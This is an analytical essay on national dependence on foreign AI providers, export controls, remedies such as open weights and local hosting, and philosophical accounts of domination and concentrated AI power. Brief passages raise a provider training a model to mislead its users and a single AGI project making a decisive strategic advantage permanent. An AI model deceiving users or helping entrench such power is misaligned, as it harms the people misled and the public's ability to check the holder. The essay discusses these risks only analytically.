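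Chip controls have always had gaps. In April, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cited more efficient algorithms, weak enforcement and a fast-growing grey market. Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in data centres abroad until a US rule restricted this in November. The rule makes the controls harder to avoid, but it does not affect chips that Chinese companies already have or that China makes itself. If it slows Chinese developers' releases, people in other countries who use Chinese open-weight models as a substitute for American ones will have to wait longer for better versions.

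The cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and 3.5-fold a year since 2020. On this trend, the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs as much as 180 megawatts of power.

Repeating what someone else has already done is getting cheaper. Better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result about every eight months, which makes it about 2.8 times cheaper each year. These two trends give a rough estimate of how far behind a country with less money would be. Let g be the yearly growth in the cost of a frontier model, a the yearly fall in the cost of repeating an old result, and k the ratio of the leaders' spending to the country's. The country's lag in years is

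L = ln k / ln(g × a)

A country that always spends a tenth as much as the leaders would be 1 to 1.2 years behind. If its budget stayed fixed while theirs grew, it would fall another five to seven months behind every year.

This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the country learns every new method as soon as the leading companies use it, but those companies keep many of their methods secret. It also assumes that the country can find the researchers, whose pay accounts for a quarter to half of development costs.

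### What each remedy would achieve

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) proposes measuring a country's independence as the share of its AI computing power that it controls itself. If a country uses ten units and controls four, its score is 0.4. But if a foreign government cuts off the other six, the score rises to 1 even though the country has lost most of its computing power. The paper also proposes measuring total computing power, which would fall from ten units to four. A government needs both figures, and also needs to know what its remaining systems can do.

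Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that most countries combine several partial remedies, because none of them removes every form of dependence.

| Remedy | Dependence it reduces | Dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access | Exposure to sudden, unexplained cutoffs | The foreign government must keep its promise |
| Running models at home | A foreign provider's ability to switch off the service | Imported chips and new versions of the model |
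| Open-weight models | The need for permission to keep using a downloaded model | Foreign developers must keep publishing new ones |
| Shared regional capacity | Reliance on distant data centres, at a lower cost to each country | Imported chips and agreement among the partners |
| Training at home | Reliance on foreign developers | Imported chips, and a growing lag if funding falls behind |

#### Guaranteed access

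Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that governments negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and compensation if access ends. This is the only remedy in the table that would preserve access to the best models. But Lutnick's second letter allowed him to change the list of approved users whenever he liked, and a treaty with a similar clause would give governments little protection.

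A promise of access to AI is easier to believe if breaking it would harm the country that made it. The Netherlands has ASML and Taiwan has TSMC, and the advanced chip industry cannot easily do without either. Such countries could make supplies that the United States needs conditional on access to AI. Most countries have nothing comparable to offer on their own, which is a reason to negotiate as a group. Access can also require political concessions. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in return for help with a planned five-gigawatt AI campus.

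#### Running models at home and using open weights

Building data centres to run models for a country's government and essential services costs between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The country could use an open-weight model or license a closed one, much as the US Department of War runs Claude on its contractors' machines. Sending a closed model's weights abroad would clearly be an export, so the US government could forbid it more easily than remote use. But once the weights had arrived, neither the US government nor the developer could easily switch the model off.

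A country can run an open-weight model without foreign permission, but open-weight models remain several months behind the best closed ones, especially in cybersecurity. Older models are good enough for much defensive work, such as sorting security alerts or reviewing code, but they help less against an attacker who has a better model.

Governments could also restrict the supply of open-weight models. China could stop its companies from publishing their next models, and in July 2026 the United States was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese ones. Company founders and large technology firms, including Microsoft and Nvidia, publicly defended open-weight models. If the United States imposed such limits and persuaded its allies to do the same, those allies could lose their main alternative to American closed models.

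Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise countries to keep their own copies of the weights, buy enough hardware to run them, and regularly practise switching over. They also recommend having at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries. In June, a US presidential memorandum similarly directed national security agencies to adapt models from a range of suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

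#### Sharing capacity and training at home

The European Union hopes to raise €200 billion for AI, partly to build four or five shared centres with about 100,000 chips each. SpaceX's Colossus 2 alone has about 550,000. The European centres would still use imported chips and would pay roughly twice the American price for industrial electricity. The governments sharing them would also have to agree on who goes first when everyone needs the machines at once, as they might during a large cyberattack.

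Britain has strong AI research but no frontier developer of its own, since the American company Alphabet owns London-based Google DeepMind. The British government has committed £2 billion to increasing public computing power twentyfold by 2030. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer uses about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster uses 25 to 35 times as much. A group of British companies is using Isambard-AI to build an open-weight national model. The project will give Britain useful skills and a fallback, but the model could not have replaced Fable 5 in June.

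Many national AI projects also rely on the suppliers they are meant to replace. About 70% of the projects tracked by the Center for a New American Security have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of these partners are American. Even a country that trained an excellent model would need new chips within a few years.

Training a frontier model is a poor use of money for most countries. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs only a few million dollars, and experts who can test and run models are useful whichever model the country uses. Woodward and Rogoyski think a country with little money would almost certainly gain more protection against cyberattacks from basic security, such as installing updates promptly.

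### Does using the power weaken it?

Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that countries may turn to Chinese AI, and CEPA, another American think tank, says European and Asian customers are already looking for more reliable suppliers. Emerson expected the weaker side to search for alternatives in this way.

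The history of satellite navigation supports this argument. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS) less accurate, and it can still deny the service in a crisis. Russia, China and the European Union spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. The European case is the strongest evidence, because most of the countries that paid for its system, Galileo, were American allies.

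A dispute over email had a similar effect on the International Criminal Court. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. The Associated Press reported that May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to a Swiss service. Some later accounts said Microsoft had cut off the whole court. The company denied suspending its services to the court but acknowledged that Khan had lost access. It remains unclear whether Microsoft or the court decided to cut him off. In October the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

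Office software is much easier to replace than a frontier model. Europe's Galileo satellite navigation system did not offer its first services until December 2016, and a country that starts building data centres after a cutoff will also need years. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) points out that Chinese models can attract customers without being the best, as long as they are useful and available. This is true for much everyday work, but a customer that needs the strongest cybersecurity model cannot yet find its equal in China.

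Graylin and Rosenwasser doubt that export controls can stop frontier AI from spreading. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that even controls that eventually fail can do a lot of harm first, because a country may go months or years without the best models while those models improve quickly. A government that wants one urgent concession may accept that its customers will later become more independent, while one that expects many disputes has more reason to save the threat of restricting access for the most important ones.

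## Whether it matters who holds the capability

Foreign users who lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 were vulnerable because other people could end their access, whatever those people's motives. Ill will at Anthropic did not cause the loss. Most people would care whether an elected government, a cautious company or a dictator held the same model, although the Fable 5 case may suggest that the holder's character hardly matters. Part of the disagreement comes from confusing what a holder can do with what a holder will do.

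### What the structural claim says

Control of a decisive AI capability gives power to whoever has it. Safeguards should not rest on the holder's goodwill, because outsiders cannot be sure that the holder is trustworthy and will stay so. People change their minds, and control can pass to someone else. If each holder had an independent 90% chance of being trustworthy, the chance that five in a row were all trustworthy would be about 59%.

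The structural claim requires only that either a company or a government could do great harm if it chose to, and it does not imply that all holders would act alike. Anthropic lost a military customer by refusing to drop two limits, while other suppliers raised no such objection. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes further than the claim requires when it describes corporate and state concentration as having "distinct patterns but similar outcomes". Showing that the outcomes are similar would require evidence of how companies and governments behave.

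The claim also does not imply that such power is wrong in itself. A surgeon has enormous power over an unconscious patient, and patients are usually better off for it. Hospitals require licences, keep records and put other staff in the room so that patients do not have to depend on the surgeon's kindness alone.

### Why the holder may still matter

A threat works only if the target believes it, so two governments with identical models could have different amounts of power if one has a better record of keeping its word. This limits the structural claim, because the models alone do not determine how much power their holder has. But the target responds to its beliefs about the holder's intentions, not to the intentions themselves, so a dishonest government with a good reputation can obtain the same concessions as an honest one until others discover its dishonesty.

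Positions also attract and select certain kinds of people. Those who want control over others have more reason to seek a job that offers it, and a race between companies may favour leaders who take risks. An election or a careful board can select for better qualities. Outsiders can inspect and change the selection process, but not a leader's private motives. A good process is therefore a safeguard, though it cannot guarantee how someone will behave with far more power than anyone has had before.

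The most damaging objection is that the same AI capability gives its holders very different freedom of action, depending on the law and the office they hold. An American president commands an army but has to face courts, Congress and elections, while a dictator with the same model may face none of these. A company's founders have no army, but if they control the shareholder votes, few people can dismiss them.

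The structural claim can allow for this if it treats every check that a successor would inherit as part of the position. The replacement test identifies these checks. A court order against a president's policy would normally bind the next president too, but a chief executive's scruples do not pass to a successor. The revised claim no longer implies that control of AI decides everything, only that it adds to the powers a position already has. Control of AI can also weaken the checks on a position, since colleagues' refusal to cooperate is a check only while the holder needs them.

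People also create the structures, as when developers decide whether to publish weights and legislatures decide what a company may keep secret. Early holders may make choices that later ones cannot undo. Stead and Hobbs point out that leadership has often changed because a leader died or a society's values shifted, while values built into AI systems could persist through both.

If the first holder of a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) could make its position permanent, its character would matter enormously because no one would succeed it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. If progress then became extremely fast, the project might hand power back by publishing its models or giving the weights to political leaders, but only if it chose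 to. Outsiders could do very little about a bad holder in that position, which is a better reason to prevent the position from arising than to look for someone fit to hold it.

### Pettit and the kind master

Even a holder who never abuses its power may leave others less free. The philosopher Philip Pettit develops this idea from Roman political thought in *Domination and Subordination* (2026). In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, he describes the Romans' example of a slave with a kind master. The slave may do whatever he likes, but he is unfree because he still has a master.

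Pettit calls this condition domination. Someone dominates another person's choice if they have the power to interfere in it more or less at will. Interfering means removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. In Pettit's example, an employer lets a worker speak about politics but could fire the worker for it, so the worker speaks only with the employer's permission.

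An AI provider could remove a customer's option by closing an account, replace it with a more expensive one by raising the price, or misrepresent it by training a model to mislead. If nothing outside the provider would stop it from doing these things, the customer depends on the provider's will even if it never does them. A court-enforceable notice period or a second supplier reduces this dependence.

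A company's promise to behave well does much less to reduce domination than external checks do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains that Pettit and his allies require external checks and deny that the powerful can reduce domination by regulating themselves. Pettit accepts that checks other than laws, such as social norms or the prospect of ostracism, may be enough to restrain the powerful. His test is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

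Critics reply that, on this view, domination is almost everywhere. A very strong person could overpower most people in a room, and a caregiver could harm a patient. Pettit limits the complaint to basic liberties, such as communicating, moving house, making contracts and managing one's own affairs. By that standard, a provider that could withdraw an image generator would hardly dominate its users as people, but one whose model controlled access to jobs or bank accounts might.

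#### Does the dominator's character matter?

The political scientist Ian Shapiro imagines a playground bully who could beat up any of the smaller children but is known to attack only the black ones. It seems odd to say that he dominates the white children just as much. Melvin Rogers, who studies black American political thought, adds that nineteenth-century writers such as David Walker and Maria Stewart wanted to change how white Americans regarded black people, as well as limit what they could do to them. Both arguments show that external checks may not remove everything victims object to, but not that goodwill can replace the checks, since the white children are safe only until the bully's preferences change.

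The philosopher Niko Kolodny emphasizes subordination, or standing below another person in a hierarchy. It arises only when the people involved act on the difference in power, endorse it or submit to it. Pettit notes that a stronger person could therefore presumably end the subordination by declining to use or endorse that power, but the domination would continue. Kolodny also holds that only individual people can subordinate one another, so a customer could be subordinate to a company's founder but not to the company. He accepts that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable too.

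Pettit's account also requires a dominator, and some of the problems with AI may not have one. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people could lose influence without anyone planning it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, nineteenth-century labour reformers made an argument of this kind, that a worker without land or tools might be free to refuse any particular boss, but not all of them. A country that can choose among American AI providers, but needs at least one of them, is in a similar position.

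#### Does domination bring moral judgment back in?

Pettit says it doesn't matter who holds the capability. He uses "arbitrary power" to mean unchecked power, and an observer can tell whether power is checked without deciding whether it is just. Similarly, someone can define plagiarism as passing off another person's work as one's own, and recognise a case of it, before considering whether it is wrong.

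Pettit's account of which cases are clearly objectionable still requires judgment about which liberties matter for living well and how much security is adequate. Democratic control of a state raises a similar difficulty, because no citizen controls a large state alone, and calling each citizen's share of control fair is a moral claim. The structural claim does not depend on these judgments, because whether a provider can cut off a hospital at will is a factual question. Pettit offers one reason to care about the answer even when the provider behaves well.

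### Lukes on whether power can be defined without values

Steven Lukes (1974), in *Power: A Radical View*, argues that defining power already involves value judgments. Dahl studied decisions over which people openly disagreed. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied that a group can also prevail by keeping an issue from coming up for decision. Lukes thought this still missed the most effective use of power, which is to shape what people want so that they never object. An AI company might defeat a bill in parliament or stop anyone from introducing it. It might also influence whether voters want such a bill, if most of them ask its assistant whether the bill is needed.

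Lukes reasons that people affect one another all the time, so any useful definition of power must pick out the significant effects. By his definition, A exercises power over B when A affects B in a manner contrary to B's interests. He calls power "ineradicably value-dependent" because people disagree about what those interests are.

If an assistant persuades a million users to sleep more and see their friends less, both changes show the provider's power by Dahl's measure. Under Lukes's definition, only a change that harms the users counts as an exercise of power, so someone has to judge which change is harmful. Lukes would leave that judgment to the users, deciding relatively independently of the provider. That independence is hard to arrange if they use the same assistant to think the question over.

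*Power: a 'family resemblance' concept* (Haugaard, 2010) argues that Lukes did not go far enough, because "power" covers a family of related ideas with no single correct definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* notes that scholars dispute even whether the concept is inherently contested.

Lukes is right that values guide the choice of what to measure. But two people who have agreed to study whether a ministry signs a contract can estimate a provider's influence on that decision even if they disagree about whether the ministry should sign. The definition of power as getting others to do what they would otherwise resist works well for threats and bargaining, but less well for an AI system that changes what people want before they think of resisting.

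### How a leading state could make restraint believable

If goodwill is a poor safeguard, a state with a large lead in AI needs another way to reassure its rivals. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) to threaten their survival. They begin with what a state would lose by breaking a promise.

Let V be what an aggressive state would gain by using its advantage, and m the cost of a measure meant to show restraint. If the state pays m only when it breaks its promise, then attacking is worth V − m and holding back is worth 0. It holds back when

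V ≤ m

But if the state loses m in advance whatever it does later, attacking is worth V − m and holding back is worth −m, so attacking is better by V however large m is. An aggressive state would therefore accept the loss, wait until it was strong enough and then attack.

In the basic version of this model, both kinds of state would accept a penalty for breaking the promise, so the rival can't tell from this which kind it is facing. A large enough penalty still works because it makes attack unprofitable even for an aggressive state, but a penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to. If AI also made the country far richer, a fine that seems huge today could become trivial.

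Patell and Guest therefore propose using several measures together, none of which they consider sufficient alone.

| Measure | How it could reassure rivals | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomacy | Gives repeated evidence of current aims | Words cost little and reveal little about aims after a large gain in power |
| Officials with a record of restraint | Suggests that current leaders would not attack | Rivals may not know the record, and officials can leave or change |
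| Training models to respect other states' sovereignty | Models might refuse to help with an attack | Training is unreliable, and rivals cannot easily check for altered or secret models |
| Chips that block certain capabilities | Limits what models can do, whoever gives the orders | The technology may take years, and general research ability could still produce weapons |
| More oversight of secret weapons programmes | Lets more legislators learn of new weapons | May alarm rivals by suggesting that such weapons are close |
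| A stronger role for Congress before a first strike | Gives more people a chance to object | Legal definitions may not cover an automated or covert attack |

The last weakness has precedents. American governments argued that the 2011 air strikes on Libya were not "hostilities" under the law that limits military action without Congress's approval, and that the 2018 strikes on Syria were not war in the constitutional sense. A bill proposed in 2014 would have covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by AI systems might fall outside those terms, because it could involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

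Another problem with training limits into a model is that its successors may not inherit them. A model that refuses to help with an attack might still help build a new model that does not refuse. Developers could try to make each generation pass on the limit to the next, but nobody knows how to do this reliably. If they succeeded, they might make it impossible to correct a bad limit.

#### Measures that would give up some control

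Patell and Guest also consider three more speculative measures. In the first, the United States would give a third party control of valuable assets and lose them if it attacked. These could be AI chips in another country, which American companies could use remotely but the host could seize or destroy. The deterrent would then be a material loss instead of damage to reputation. But the chips might be worth little compared with the gains from a DSA, and an aggressive United States might take them back by force. The host would have to act quickly, so the United States would need to attack the host and its main target at the same time.

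The second measure is to build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Such weapons would have to make up a large part of the arsenal, because otherwise the United States could attack with the rest. Rivals would need to inspect them to make sure nobody had removed the limits. Each side would also have a reason to deceive the sensors, the owner by faking an attack and the enemy by hiding one. A simpler limit, such as disabling a missile when it enters a particular country's airspace, would be easier to check, though it would not prevent every kind of first strike.

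The third is a system that would automatically disable important American assets, such as the power supply of military data centres, if it detected an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran offers a partial precedent. If a participant reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An automatic system for military assets would be much riskier, because a false alarm or a forged signal could disable the defences of a country that had done nothing wrong.

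Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such measures today, and are not sure it should. Except for the choice of officials, nearly all their proposals are meant to restrain a future leader whose character nobody yet knows. Their work therefore applies the structural claim in practice, and its many gaps show how hard the claim is to act on.

### Spreading capabilities or keeping them in few hands

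Governments could try to ensure that more than one actor holds the capability, instead of restraining a single holder. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay posted on an online forum, argues against letting one AI project gain a decisive strategic advantage over the rest of the world. The essay is deliberately one-sided, but it concedes that a single project may be unavoidable or even the best available option. High safety standards may be harder to agree on when there are many developers.

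Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively opposes a single project because of the risk from concentrated power, but calls the overall balance of arguments very unclear. A merger would end competition among Western projects, leave the rest of the world with less access to advanced AI, and tie the remaining project more closely to the US government. China might speed up its own work in response, so Forethought does not assume that a merger would slow the international race.

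*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes the case for concentration. It proposes a public-private partnership, led by the United States and its allies, that would have first and perhaps eventually exclusive claim to the most advanced chips and would carry out most frontier training runs before anyone else. The paper concedes that this could reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to one, and that a single approach might stifle useful experiments. It therefore calls for strong oversight by Congress and the courts. It also notes that the rising cost of training is already pushing the field towards a few very large companies, so power might become concentrated even without such a project.

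Supporters of concentration worry that each additional holder adds another chance of misuse, theft or a serious accident. How much this matters depends on whether the other holders can stop an attempt at something catastrophic.

| Number of holders | Chance of catastrophe if nobody can stop an attempt | Chance if the others stop nine attempts in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2%, since there are no others |
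| 5 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 10 | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 18% |

If nobody can stop an attempt, every extra holder increases the risk. With good defences, five holders are safer than one, but a hundred are much more dangerous. This calculation leaves out the harm a single holder could do by ruling badly for a long time, which is the main concern of those who oppose concentration. It also assumes that the holders' risks are independent, although a race between them could make them all more careless at once.

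Spreading a capability does not always end domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Andreas Schmidt's example of two equally skilled gunslingers with no law to restrain them. Schmidt concludes that they dominate each other because either can kill the other. Two states with equally destructive AI and no defence against it would be in much the same position.

The dispute is partly about whether to spread access to models, their weights, or control over decisions about their use. Cotra's proposed rule that companies must sell any model they use internally would give more people access, but the seller could still cut them off unless something prevented it. Publishing the weights removes that power, but anyone can then remove the safeguards. Control over decisions could be spread by, for example, requiring several independent bodies to approve a dangerous use. This lets only a few people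 hold the weights without leaving the decision to one person, but it works only if those bodies understand the system and can refuse approval without losing their positions.

For most everyday uses, the case for spreading AI widely is strong, because one user's misuse does limited harm and dependence on a single provider is a real drawback. For capabilities that a few people could use to kill many others, and against which there is no good defence, it seems safer to have a small number of holders under outside control. Cybersecurity falls between these cases, because defenders can repair software if they get the capability before attackers do.

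Developers can publish weights later but cannot take them back, which favours caution at first. But a restriction can become just as hard to reverse if it lasts long enough that the holder can refuse to lift it.
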